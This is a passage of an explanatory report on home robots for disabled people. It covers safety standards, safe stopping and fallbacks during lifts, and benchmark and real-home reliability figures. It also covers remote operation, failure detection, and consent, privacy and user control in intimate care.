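A robot's protective functions must be more reliable when an injury would be more serious, the hazard is more likely, or the person is less able to avoid it. A disabled person who can't step back or push the robot's arm away has less chance of avoiding the hazard, so a robot built for them should need more reliable protection than the same robot in an office.

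The draft relies on ISO 13849, an older machinery standard that grades protective functions by dangerous failures per hour. Its second-highest grade allows fewer than one such failure per million hours, or 114 years of continuous running. Engineers can show that an emergency stop or a speed limiter meets this grade, but they have no comparable way to show it for a learned robot policy. The practical answer is to let the policy make mistakes within speed and force limits that almost never fail. These limits work well when the worst mistake is pressing too hard, but they help less when the robot lets go of someone, because letting go takes no force.

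The draft has two large gaps for support work. It excludes robots that are medical devices and sets no requirements for transporting people. ISO also removed the old edition's clauses on robots that carry a person. In a footnote, ISO tells manufacturers to consider whether some of the body measurements and movement speeds in other standards suit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children". The footnote doesn't mention disabled adults, whose reach, speed and balance may differ just as much.

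Nor do other robot standards fill the gap on lifting:

| Standard | What it covers | Does it cover a robot lifting a person at home? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, new edition in draft | Service robots, including those in homes | No requirements for transporting people |
| ISO 25785-1, in draft | Industrial robots that must balance actively | No, industrial workplaces only |
| ISO 10218-1, published in 2025 | Industrial robots | No, excludes lifting people and aids for disabled people |
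| ISO 25874, in draft | Rules common to industrial and service robots | No, excludes lifting people |
| ISO 10535 | Hoists for transferring disabled people | Yes for a hoist, but with no category for a robot's arms |

The exclusions for industrial robots come from ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, and the exclusions for the common rules come from a working draft with the same title. BSI's *Assistive products — Hoists for the transfer of persons* lists the machines the hoist standard covers, including mobile, wall-mounted and ceiling-mounted hoists and their slings and seats. This is another point in favour of a robot that operates a hoist, because a standard already covers the part that bears the person's weight.

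ISO's page for *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists the new ISO 13482 as a final draft awaiting approval. It was still unpublished when a guide for Robot Magazine found that none of five ISO texts relevant to humanoids had come out, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and far fewer with standards.

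### How hard may a robot press?

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 incorporates earlier guidance on robots that work beside people, including ways to limit their power and force, and adds a test of the maximum force that one class of robot can exert. The standard doesn't cover places open to people of all ages or to adults who aren't at work. Limits suitable for a healthy warehouse worker may be too high for someone with brittle bones or fragile skin.

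Limits on collision force are also the wrong kind of rule for a lift. The University of Washington's feeding arm stops at about one newton near the face, but holding up a 50-kilogram person takes about 500. Whether that force hurts depends on how it is spread. Over 1,000 square centimetres of padded forearm and chest, 500 newtons comes to 5 kilopascals, but through 10 square centimetres of fingertip it would be 500 kilopascals. A useful rule for lifting would therefore limit the pressure on each part of the body and how long it lasts, with lower limits for some people.

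Accidental blows still matter, because a robot that can lift an adult can also injure one. Yang and colleagues mention a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleged that the company's humanoids could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

### What the law requires

In the EU, a new Machinery Regulation replaces the old directive on 20 January 2027. INRS (2025), the French institute for workplace safety, lists new requirements on cybersecurity and autonomous mobile machines, and a separate INRS article describes rules for machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. Following a standard is normally the easiest way for a manufacturer to show that it meets such requirements. If the standard isn't finished, the law still applies, but the manufacturer has to find its own way to show that the robot is safe.

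The rules that apply to a robot depend on its use rather than its appearance. Le Fil Robotique notes that the same humanoid may fall under different standards on a production line and as a service robot. EU medical-device law covers products that the maker intends to compensate for a disability, and the US Food and Drug Administration already regulates powered patient lifts as medical devices. A company can probably stay out of both systems if it sells a robot to fold laundry, but probably not if it sells the same robot to lift disabled people. Each new task could bring another set of tests for a general-purpose robot of any shape, so manufacturers have a reason to market theirs only for housework, even if owners then try using them for bodily care.

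US rules for other home robots are looser. AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* describes them as fragmented and their consumer-safety frameworks as outdated. *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* finds existing policies in the US, UK and EU insufficient and recommends mandatory testing and certification.

Eide and Holt would set stricter rules for anything involving touch. They would let a robot give physical assistance only while a person supervises it live, and take part in clinical tasks only as a tool used by a health worker. That would be sensible for the first robots that lift people, but it would remove most of the labour saving, because someone would have to watch nearly all of the morning visit.

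### Why cutting the power can make a robot fall

On most machines, the emergency stop cuts the power. A robot arm that is bolted to a table and has brakes then stops where it is, and a wheeled robot stays upright. A two-legged robot can fall, because it needs its motors to keep correcting its balance. The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power".

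A standing robot falls quickly once its motors stop. If it is modelled as a stiff pole with its weight concentrated 0.9 metres above the floor, a small lean soon starts to grow by a factor of about 2.7 every √(0.9/9.8) ≈ 0.3 seconds. Starting from one degree, the lean reaches 30 degrees after about 1.2 seconds. If the knees went limp, the robot would collapse sooner. A person in a wheelchair beside it has almost no chance of getting clear.

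The controller can stop a robot more gently by halting its movement and leaving the motors on, or by bringing it to a stable position, such as kneeling, before cutting the power. Both methods need a working controller, and a faulty controller may be the reason somebody pressed the emergency stop button.

Mobile robots in warehouses stay safe mainly by avoiding people and stopping when one comes too close, as a speaker explains in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*. A support robot can't rely on distance in this way, because helping somebody dress requires being close enough to touch them. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues for several levels of response, such as slowing down or moving away, so that a robot rarely needs a full shutdown. That seems right, though the shutdown still has to be safe. Until standards exist, users bear the risk of injury from robot falls, as AgriTechTomorrow's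 *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) points out.

This problem comes from the robot's legs, not from its general-purpose design or the rest of its human form. A humanoid on a wide wheeled base avoids most of it but can't climb stairs.

### Stopping while holding a person

Putting the robot on wheels doesn't make its arms safe if the power fails during a lift. If the arms go limp, the person falls. If brakes lock the joints, the person hangs in a rigid grip that can't yield to a spasm or a struggle for breath, and a relative may not be able to open it.

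Eide and Holt set out five steps for a robot in difficulty: secure whatever it is holding, announce the problem, withdraw to a safe position, notify the person responsible, and wait. These steps suit a robot carrying a tray, but a robot carrying a person can't withdraw until it has put the person down, and it can't wait long to do that.

The safest response changes during the transfer. While the person's weight is still on the mattress, the robot can slide its arms out. Just after lifting, it should lower the person back onto the bed. Near the end, finishing the move into the chair is probably safer than going back. Halfway across, with neither surface in reach, the robot may have to hold the person against its chest and move slowly to whichever is nearer. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) similarly argues that engineers should define the approved ways of ending an industrial robot's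 task in advance. For a transfer, that means planning how to end it safely from every stage, with enough reserve battery to do so.

A good fallback could do more for safety than a slightly better lift. If one transfer in 1,000 goes wrong and the robot then lowers the person safely 99 times out of 100, one transfer in 100,000 ends in a fall. At four transfers a day, that is about one fall in 68 years. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the fallback fails independently of the lift. A robot that loses track of the person's legs while lifting will probably be unable to locate them while lowering.

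A fallback action can cause harm if the machine has misread the situation. Yang and colleagues describe a driverless taxi in San Francisco that began to pull over when it should have stayed still, dragging a pedestrian along the street. Pulling over is normally safe. Lowering a person is normally safe too, but a support robot that does this as a fallback could injure someone whose foot is caught in the bed rail.

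For that reason, a lifting robot also needs a release that works without its software or main power and that a relative or neighbour could learn to use in a minute. Many powered hoists already have a manual way to lower the person. If a hoist's motor stops, the sling still holds the person, who can usually wait there, uncomfortably, until somebody comes.

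## How reliable are general-purpose robots in homes today?

General-purpose robots are not yet reliable enough to do most household jobs alone. The best ones fold simple laundry well and can tidy rooms they have never seen, but in simulated homes they still fail most multi-step chores. Little evidence comes from lived-in homes, and most of that is from the companies that make the robots.

### Where the 12% figure comes from

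Robots succeed in only 12.4% of simulated household tasks, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 simulated activities based on surveys of what people want robots to do. Stanford HAI's summary, *Inside the AI Index*, rounds the figure to 12% and describes the activities as "real household tasks", such as folding clothes and washing dishes, although the robots attempted them in a simulator.

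The figure is the winning team's score in a 2025 competition. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Past Events* describes 50 full-length household tasks, with 10,000 demonstrations for teams to train their policies on. The winner also scored 26% on a measure that gives partial credit, so its robot met about a quarter of a task's goals on average.

Success rates differ widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Robot Learning Collective's *Winning Behavior 1K Challenge*, the winning team's own account, reports that the robot had almost mastered some tasks but failed others in all ten trials. This unevenness helps the user, because someone whose robot reliably does six chores out of 50 can learn which six to ask for, whereas a robot with a 12% chance of success at every chore would be useless.

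Showing only the best of several attempts at a task can also make a robot look more reliable than it is. The competition's 2026 rules forbid teams from doing this (BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2026), but no such rule applies to companies' promotional videos.

### Newer simulator tests

*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany et al., 2026) trained four policies on 300 simulated kitchen tasks, with 100 human demonstrations of each. The best policy completed 43.0% of single-skill tasks, such as opening a drawer. It completed 9.6% of the multi-step tasks it had trained on and 4.4% of those it hadn't, even though the kitchens had been used in training.

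Much of that fall happens because every skill in a sequence has to work. If each skill works 43% of the time, two in a row work 18% of the time and three in a row 8%. A robot can also finish one step in a way that spoils the next, for example by putting a cup down where its arm can't reach it later. Agia describes a method that estimates the chance of a whole sequence succeeding and takes later movements into account when choosing each one.

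*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) used 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks to test policies trained only on recordings of real robots. The best policy, π0.5 from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, completed 28.0% of attempts overall and 13.5% on the most complex tasks. The company's 2024 model, π0, completed only 5.0% overall, so these scores can go out of date quickly.

The simulator also recorded mistakes in runs that counted as successes. In one, the robot dropped a milk jug short of the bin and mistakenly put an orange in the bin before finishing the task. Such mistakes would hardly matter when clearing a table, but they could be serious if the robot were fetching medication.

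X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) shows how much unfamiliar conditions reduce robots' success rates. The company tested four policies on 44 simulated tasks. The best completed 53.9% in conditions like those in its training, and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. The simulator can vary conditions such as lighting, objects, instruction wording and table height, all of which also vary between homes.

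X Square Robot compared one model's scores in the simulator with its scores on a real robot and found a correlation of 0.84. High scores in this simulator therefore tend to go with high scores in reality. But a policy that scores 34.3% in the simulator could do better or worse in a real kitchen, because a correlation doesn't show that the scores are equal.

All the results in this table come from simulators:

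| Test | What the robot has to do | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RLBench | 18 short tasks, such as stacking objects | 89.4% |
| X2Real, familiar conditions | 44 tasks, many with several steps | 53.9% |
| RoboCasa365, single skills | One kitchen action, such as opening a drawer | 43.0% |
| X2Real, unfamiliar conditions | Tasks with changes from the training set-up | 34.3% |
| RoboLab | 120 pick-and-place tasks | 28.0% |
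| BEHAVIOR-1K, 2025 competition | 50 full household tasks | 12.4% |
| RoboCasa365, new multi-step tasks | Kitchen jobs the policy had not trained on | 4.4% |

The RLBench figure comes from the AI Index, which reports that the best score in 2022 was only about 48%. A company could truthfully advertise a success rate of nearly 90% or under 5%, depending on how long and unfamiliar the tasks were. Rankings also change between benchmarks. NVIDIA's GR00T beat π0.5 in RoboCasa365, but a later version of GR00T scored only 7.2% in RoboLab, far behind π0.5.

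These tests mostly measure whether the robot finishes the task, not whether it does so safely. ResponsibleRobotBench, also covered in the AI Index, counts a success only if the robot completes the task and avoids hazards such as fire or electric shock. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 64%, but it dates from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

### From the simulator to a real robot

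A doctoral thesis from the Georgia Institute of Technology gives an unusually direct comparison between simulated and real performance. Gu (2026), in *Toward Robust, Contact-Aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, trained a small humanoid, the Booster T1, to walk up to objects and handle them. It succeeded more than 90% of the time in simulation. In the laboratory, with 20 trials of each task, the results were lower:

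| Task | Success on the real robot, in a laboratory |
|---|---|
| Walk to a table and pick up a box | 70% |
| Pick up a box and put it on another table | 50% |
| Open a door and walk through it | 75% |

With so few trials, the 50% result is compatible with a true rate of about 27% to 73%, but even 73% is well below the simulated figure.

When the robot failed, it had usually tripped or missed its grip on the box or door handle. It located objects with either a motion-capture system or printed markers that its camera could recognise, which a home wouldn't have. But it often recovered from mistakes, such as by taking small steps closer and trying again when it missed the door handle.

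### Evidence from real homes

The most useful survey of real robots is *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February review for the research group Epoch AI. They assessed six household chores and judged that only two, folding basic laundry and tidying a bedroom, were close to ready for use. They considered watering plants, cleaning a kitchen and taking out the rubbish further from ready, and cooking the furthest.

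The best evidence of robots working in new homes comes from Physical Intelligence. The company trained its π0.5 model on data from around 104 homes, then had a robot running the model put clothes in baskets, put objects away and make beds in homes that were not in the training data. The robot often failed on its first try. The company reports that a later model, π0.6, can fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

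Most other figures come from simpler settings. In the table below, the companies themselves reported the results, and Rivière and Denain collected them.

| Chore | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts (Physical Intelligence) | 95% success | Company test |
| Folding harder items such as jeans (Physical Intelligence) | 75% success | Company test |
| A set of difficult tasks, including turning a key (Physical Intelligence) | About 52% success | Company test |
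| Folding over 850 napkins in 24 hours (DYNA Robotics) | 99.4% success, no human help | Company test |
| Folding over 200,000 towels (DYNA Robotics) | 99% passed quality checks | Commercial laundry |
| Loading and unloading a dishwasher (Figure) | No success rate; larger items only | Company demonstration |

DYNA's figures are impressive, and its robot folded the towels for ten paying clients. But towels and napkins are nearly uniform, and the robot folds them all day in one place. A person's laundry includes bras, fitted sheets and inside-out jumpers. Physical Intelligence's robot took about twenty times as long as a human to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

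The results for Figure and Google DeepMind are less informative about homes. Figure had not shown its humanoid loading a dishwasher in a new kitchen. The DeepMind results in the review include lacing shoes and plugging cables into a computer. These are hard tests of dexterity, but they don't show how well its robots would work in an unfamiliar flat.

Rivière and Denain estimate that household robots are two to ten times slower than people, which matters more when helping someone get up than when doing laundry.

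Some robots already do paid cleaning outside homes. Loki Robotics reports running eight-hour shifts on campuses and company premises for more than six months. Its wheeled robot can carry a rubbish bag through a building and use the lift, but it has only one arm and can't tie the bag. The company acknowledges that many unusual situations needed a remote operator. A customer can't tell how much of the work the robot does alone without knowing how often an operator stepped in.

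### Neo and the other humanoids on sale

1X's Neo is the clearest example of a humanoid sold for ordinary homes. According to Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit*, a buyer can pay $20,000 for priority delivery, or subscribe for $499 a month and receive the robot later. 1X planned to start in the United States in 2026 and expand to other countries in 2027.

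At the $25 an hour used in the earlier examples, $499 a month pays for about 20 hours of human support, or 39 minutes a day. The subscription saves money only if Neo replaces more paid work than that. This is possible for someone whose worker does a lot of housework, but not for someone who mainly needs help with washing and dressing.

1X opened a factory in Hayward, California, with a target of 10,000 home humanoid robots in its first year. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reported that the first robots were going to the company's own laboratory and home-testing programmes before any went to customers. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of 2026 as the target for the first private deliveries. It is unclear how many customers had received a Neo by early December 2026.

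It is also unclear how much Neo can do without an operator. 1X (2026) announced in January that new software lets the robot use what it has learned from internet video to attempt tasks with unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar places. This is the company's own claim, and attempting a task does not mean completing it. Merritt (2026) reported in February that Neo still needed help with chores. Rivière and Denain judged that a demonstration of Neo watering plants did not appear to be autonomous.

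Later reports also describe limited autonomy. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, described new water-resistant hands that can sense touch and control their grip, but concluded that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, wrote for a Polish technology site that operators would control the robot at first. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, still described Neo as relying on an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

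There has been little independent testing of how reliable these robots are in homes. *1X opens preorders for NEO, a humanoid home robot*, a Particle News summary of other outlets' reporting, mentions independent demonstrations in which Neo was slow, had trouble balancing and did little by itself. Those demonstrations date from around the time preorders opened, so the robot may have improved since.

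Neo runs for about four hours on a charge. That would cover a morning and an evening visit, but someone who wants help throughout the day would have to fit requests around charging. Its makers rate it to lift about 70 kilograms and carry about 25. The lifting figure is twice AIREC's limit, but a person is much harder to hold than a box, so it doesn't show that Neo could lift someone safely.

Other humanoids are available, though mostly for different buyers. The AI Index lists Unitree's R1, which is aimed at research and industry, from $4,900. Rivière and Denain put Figure's humanoid at $130,000. The AI Index also notes that most companies in this field describe future milestones and intended uses instead of publishing verified results from robots at work.

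### How remote operators would change the work

A remote operator can make an unreliable robot useful, since a person can often finish a job that the robot can't finish on its own. 1X calls its version "Expert" mode. The value of remote operation depends on how often the operator has to step in, and it also creates a privacy problem because a stranger can see into the home.

If a robot works two hours a day and needs an operator for 10% of that time, or 12 minutes, one operator on an eight-hour shift could in theory look after 40 robots. At the median support worker's wage of $18.39 an hour, the operator would cost about $3.70 per home each day, much less than a visit.

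But people need help at the same times. If all 40 want to get up between seven and nine in the morning, and each needs six minutes of an operator's attention, there are four hours of work to do in two. The company would need at least two operators, and more to avoid making people wait partway through a task such as putting on a shirt.

If the operator has to control the robot the whole time, the robot saves only travel, and the task will probably take longer than it would by hand. That could still be valuable for very short jobs. No agency will send a worker across town to pick up a dropped phone, but a remote operator could do it in a few minutes.

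Companies also use operators because recordings of their work can train the next version of the policy. 1X plans to improve Neo this way. The AI Index reports that the Chinese company AgiBot runs about 100 remotely controlled humanoids for up to 17 hours a day, largely to collect such data. If the training works, early customers' robots may need operators more often than later customers' robots do.

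### Falls, breakdowns and repairs

Gu has worked with five humanoid or two-legged robots, including Unitree's G1 and Figure's 02, and says hardware breakdowns, scarce spare parts and long repairs are persistent obstacles. He wants robots that don't need repeated calibration, don't overheat and can survive a fall. Students push these research machines hard, so a household robot may do better, but a person could not depend on a robot with these problems to get out of bed.

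Humanoid robots have become much better at walking. With one of Gu's controllers, a full-size humanoid called Digit walked over sloped, uneven and sandy ground that the controller had not trained on. But the Booster T1 sometimes tripped on its way to a box indoors. A support robot would have to walk while reaching for things all day, which is harder than just walking.

The longest working record in the AI Index is from a BMW factory in South Carolina, where Figure's 02 robot ran for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months and loaded over 90,000 parts. A home robot running eight hours a day would reach 1,250 hours in about five months. The record doesn't include how often the robot broke down or needed help, which a household would most want to know.

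Manufacturers seldom publish the average time between repairs, and even that would be only half of what a user needs. The share of days on which a robot works is

availability = time between breakdowns ÷ (time between breakdowns + time out of use).

A robot that breaks down every 90 days and spends 14 days at the manufacturer for repairs is available 87% of the time. If the company delivers a replacement the next day, the owner has a working robot 99% of the time. To reach 98% with two-week repairs, the robot would have to run for nearly two years between breakdowns. A good replacement service may therefore be easier to achieve than a robot that rarely breaks down, though the service will be harder to provide in a remote town.

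### Why learned policies fail in unfamiliar rooms

A learned policy works best in situations that resemble its training examples. According to Agia, even the most capable current policies can fail after a change in an object's shape or position, the lighting, or the phrasing of a request. The policy may also have learned the wrong cue. For example, if every cup in the training recordings stood on a wooden table, the policy might partly rely on the wood.

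People can't easily tell when a robot's control policy is near the limits of its training, because a room that looks ordinary to its owner may still differ from the training data in a way that affects the robot's performance. Support equipment makes this more likely, since few training kitchens contain a hoist, a commode or a wheelchair parked in front of the dishwasher.

Adding variety to the training often helps, but not always. In simulation, Gu's humanoid failed every time it started from positions far outside its original training. After further training with gradually more varied starting positions, it succeeded more than 80% of the time. He then tried to make the robot more tolerant of errors in locating the box by adding random errors of about a centimetre during training. Its real-world success at picking it up fell from 70% to 25% because its hand movements became chaotic.

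### Detecting a failure and asking for help

Since some failures are unavoidable, a robot needs a way to detect them. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm that stores and retrieves goods, already calls a person in the rare cases when it can't handle an item. Agia's system, Sentinel, tries to detect failures in robots with learned policies by running two checks at once.

One of Sentinel's checks detects erratic behaviour by comparing the robot's successive plans. The policy plans a short run of movements, carries out the first few, then plans again. If it plans 16 movements and carries out eight, the last eight of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same moments, so they should roughly agree. If the old plan passes to the left of a glass and the new one passes to the right, the robot may hit the glass. Sentinel measures this disagreement and raises an alarm when it exceeds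 a threshold. Researchers set the threshold using recordings of successful runs.

The other check catches a robot that has stalled, for example with its hand against a cupboard. The first check misses this because the robot's plans still agree with each other. The second check uses a model that processes both images and language to assess from video whether the robot is making progress. It is slower, but a stalled robot usually needs less urgent attention.

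In simulated and laboratory tests, which included closing a box and tucking in a chair, Sentinel detected more than 97% of failures. That is very promising, but an alarm at any point in a failed run counted as a detection, so some alarms may have come too late to prevent the failure. A late alarm is good enough when a robot fails to tuck in a chair, but it would not stop the robot from spilling hot tea on someone.

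False alarms also matter. If a robot does 40 jobs a day and fails at two of them, and Sentinel catches 97% of failures, it will miss one about every 17 days. If Sentinel also raises a false alarm on 5% of the successful jobs (an assumed figure), it will interrupt about two of those a day. About half of the robot's calls for help would then be unnecessary, and a busy relative or remote operator might start to ignore them.

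### Almost none of this involves touching a person

The main household tests measure how well robots handle objects. RoboCasa365 is set in kitchens, and RoboLab consists of picking things up and putting them down. Only one of the 14 tasks in Rivière and Denain's review, taking someone through a large building, directly involves a person's body. The existing machine that comes closest to doing this is a self-driving wheelchair at Narita Airport in Japan, which never has to grip its passenger.

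Folding 95% of T-shirts correctly doesn't show that a robot can put one on a person. The robot can refold a shirt after a mistake, but if it bends someone's elbow badly while dressing them, they may need a doctor. It is also hard to build a failure detector for dressing. Sentinel, one such detector, needs recordings of successful runs to set its threshold, so a version for dressing would first need many safe runs with people. A camera also can't directly measure how hard a robot's arm is pressing.

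Touch sensors over the whole body would help, but Gu reports that most research has focused on hands and fingertips and that few companies sell sensors for a robot's arms and chest. His team's sensing suit cost about $4,000, and its main tests used a yoga ball, a pillow and a bucket.

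## What do dignity and control require of a care robot?

A robot could treat people badly without ever hurting them. It might pull off someone's pyjamas before they were ready, or leave its cameras on while they used the toilet. Most people would call this a loss of dignity, but engineers can't test for dignity until someone breaks it into specific requirements. Disabled people and support work regulators have already done much of this for human workers.

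### Where the requirements come from

The independent living movement began in the 1960s, when disabled students in Berkeley, California, organised to run their own support instead of leaving it to hospitals and relatives. Adolf Ratzka, who brought the movement to Sweden, explained independence as having the same choices and control over everyday life as anyone else, rather than doing everything alone. On this view, someone who can't lift a fork is independent at dinner if they decide what they eat and when. A robot that feeds them on a schedule they didn't choose doesn't make them more independent, even though it has replaced a human helper.

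The movement's ideas shaped the United Nations' 2006 *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, whose general principles include respect for dignity and the freedom to make one's own choices. UN ESCWA's *Article 19 Living independently and being included in the community* sets out the convention's article on independent living. Under it, disabled people have the right to choose where and with whom they live, and a right to support services that include personal assistance, partly to prevent isolation. Personal assistance here means human help that the disabled person directs, so a government that offered someone only a robot would probably fall short of this requirement.

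Australia's NDIS Code of Conduct requires support workers to respect people's privacy and their right to make decisions. Under the scheme's guidance on bowel care, workers ask how much of the task the person wants to do themselves.

### Requirements that a tester could check

For a robot, those rules come down to five requirements:

| Requirement | What the robot has to do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
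| Consent for each act | Explain what it is about to do, and wait for a yes before touching anyone | Count the touches that began without a yes |
| Privacy while undressed | Keep the person covered where possible, and send no pictures out of the room | Check the covering at each step, and monitor what the robot transmits during a wash |
| The person's own pace and order | Let the person choose the speed and sequence, and change both partway through | Ask for teeth before shower, then pause for ten minutes |
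| Power to stop or refuse | Respond to whatever signal the person can give, at any moment | Time how long it takes to stop safely at every stage of the task |
| No needless takeover | Leave the person any step they can do and want to do | Compare a list of those steps with what the robot did |

Frequent requests for permission can become a burden. If a robot helps someone 40 times a day and each question and answer takes ten seconds, the person spends nearly seven minutes a day on these exchanges. Most people would probably give standing permission for tasks like passing a cup, but want to be asked each time before the robot removes their clothes. They should be able to withdraw either kind of permission at any time.

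Stopping has to be especially dependable. Suppose a robot recognises the word "stop" 98% of the time and the user says it five times a day. The robot will fail to stop about once every ten days. If the user also has a button that works 98% of the time, and the two fail independently, both will fail about once every 500 days. They may not be independent, though, since a spasm could affect the user's voice and hand together. If the user says "stop" during a lift, the robot must take the safest route to a bed or chair.

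A robot's pace is easier to adjust. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) evaluates ways for people with paralysis to tell a Stretch robot how fast to move, how close to come and how often to notify them. The robot only fetched things in a kitchen, but these settings would matter even more when a robot helps someone shower.

Taking over needlessly may be the hardest fault to avoid, because developers usually reward a robot policy for finishing the task, and often for finishing it quickly. Doing up someone's buttons takes less time than waiting while they do it. A support worker with another client at ten o'clock is also tempted to take over. A robot that stays in one home has no other client, so its developers could train it to wait.

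### How much control do users want?

Not all disabled people want to make every decision themselves. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had ten people with motor impairments, aged 28 to 57, try a feeding arm in a laboratory. In the least autonomous version of the arm, the user chose the angle at which the fork stabbed the fruit, when it approached their mouth and the angle at which it arrived, and the arm carried out each choice by itself. In each of three other versions, the robot made one of those decisions. Participants tried each of these three versions twice, once with a deliberate error. Eight more people watched videos instead and answered the same questions as the participants.

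Participants showed no statistically significant preference for more or less robot autonomy. They agreed that making all three choices themselves took more effort than using a fully autonomous version they had tried earlier, but they would still use the robot that way. Letting the robot make just one of the decisions did not reduce the effort. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real preference, so it is weak evidence that autonomy makes no difference. Still, it suggests that developers shouldn't assume users always want more autonomy.

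Participants also disagreed with each other. Those with the most severe impairments gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about control and effort. One of them disliked approving every step and wanted to give a single command, but still wanted to control the speed. Another participant, who had a robot arm with no autonomy, estimated that feeding himself one piece of fruit with it would take 45 minutes. Trials in the study averaged a minute and a half.

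Participants said they would tolerate errors in about 30% of attempts to pick up food and about 25% of attempts to bring it to the mouth. The later University of Washington arm failed on 25% of its attempts to pick up food, which was within the tolerated rate, and it made far fewer errors than participants would tolerate in bringing food to the mouth. People would surely be less tolerant of a robot that made mistakes while washing them.

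Nanavati and colleagues tested the later arm and found that users felt more independent and more in control with it than when a caregiver fed them. Jonathan Ko, who used the arm at home, could pause it at any moment and steer it himself. He said a robot that kept failing at the same thing without letting him take over would have frustrated him. But when the researchers showed him how to adjust the robot's map of obstacles, he told them to automate that completely.

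*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports that more robot autonomy improved performance but reduced users' sense of agency (the feeling of being in control), so there may be a trade-off between the two.

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, looked at two things that can weaken this feeling: a robot that acts by itself, and a third party who programs or operates it. They described four versions of Stretch to 21 people at an American university. From the answers, they built a model of how much agency each version would give its user, on a five-point scale:

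| Version of the robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user steers it | 3.4 |
| It acts by itself, as the user taught it | 2.5 |
| It acts by itself, as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A hired operator steers it remotely | 1.4 |

Involving a third party reduced respondents' sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy did. For someone who trusted the operator, the last figure rose to 2.6. Respondents were mostly happy for a robot to water plants by itself, but wanted to steer it when it fetched medication or made a snack for a child with allergies. They were all aged 18 to 34 and were only imagining these robots. Someone with quadriplegia might be less willing to steer after doing it for an hour.

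These results favour a robot that users can teach and overrule, and whose autonomy they can adjust for each task. It could be a humanoid, a mobile manipulator or a feeding arm.

### Residents, relatives and staff

In elder care, other people also have opinions about when someone may refuse. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) examines plans for a robot that would find nursing-home residents, remind them about therapy and accompany them there. The study drew on interviews and group discussions with 23 people: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Interviewees picked the three most important of 14 values for each of the robot's jobs and explained their choices.

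Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. Autonomy ranked much lower, yet everyone agreed that a resident's refusal should be final, though everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try persuasion first. One therapist said that staff try at least twice, and doubted that a robot could tell when to give up. A caregiver thought some residents shouldn't walk back alone because they can't judge the danger, while two residents said they would rather go back without the robot.

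Zhong and Schmiedel also describe earlier focus groups in which older people and carers put autonomy first unless safety was at risk. Almost everything a support worker helps with carries some risk, so that exception could leave disabled people little autonomy, even over risks that non-disabled adults take without asking anyone, such as climbing a ladder or eating steak.

People differed about privacy too. One resident thought the robot could knock and come in, but another wanted it to wait for permission. All the relatives disliked the idea of giving it information about the family. This robot would never have to undress anyone, yet people still disagreed about how it should enter a room. A robot that gives intimate care will therefore need different settings for each person.

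### Does a robot free people or isolate them?

Some disabled people see a robot as a way to stop depending on other people's time. Tyler Schrenk helped design the Washington arm but died before he could try it at home. For a long time he had let only his mother feed him. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me". Ko imagined keeping a plate beside him all day and taking a bite every half hour, without feeling guilty that someone was waiting.

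Others want more privacy. *WeHelp* (2024) quotes a 70-year-old wheelchair user who found it embarrassing to use the toilet with a caregiver she didn't know. She expected to feel more comfortable with a robot, though the kind she imagined doesn't exist yet.

Philosophers have raised several objections to care robots, mostly with older people in mind. Robert and Linda Sparrow, and Noel and Amanda Sharkey, warned that robots could leave people with less human contact. *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work* (Voinea and Wangmo, 2025) describes the related fear that carers who rely on technology will neglect the human bond. Whether this happens depends largely on who gets the time a robot saves. While the arm fed Ko, his caregiver could watch a film with him. But a funder could instead cut the visit, and the morning worker may be the only person someone sees that day. Emmer De Albuquerque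 Green warns in *How concerned should we be about 'carebots'?* that people could lose access to human support if policymakers treat technology as the answer to staff shortages. A funder could meet this objection by letting the disabled person decide whether to keep the hours.

The Sharkeys also worried that people would feel like objects if machines lifted and moved them. AIREC treats people almost literally as objects, because it learned to carry a person by the same method it used to learn to put a ball in a box. Its score didn't depend on what the person wanted. Hurried human workers can treat people as objects too, and users of the Washington arm felt more in control with the robot than with a caregiver. The Sharkeys' concern is more serious for people who can't easily tell a robot to stop.

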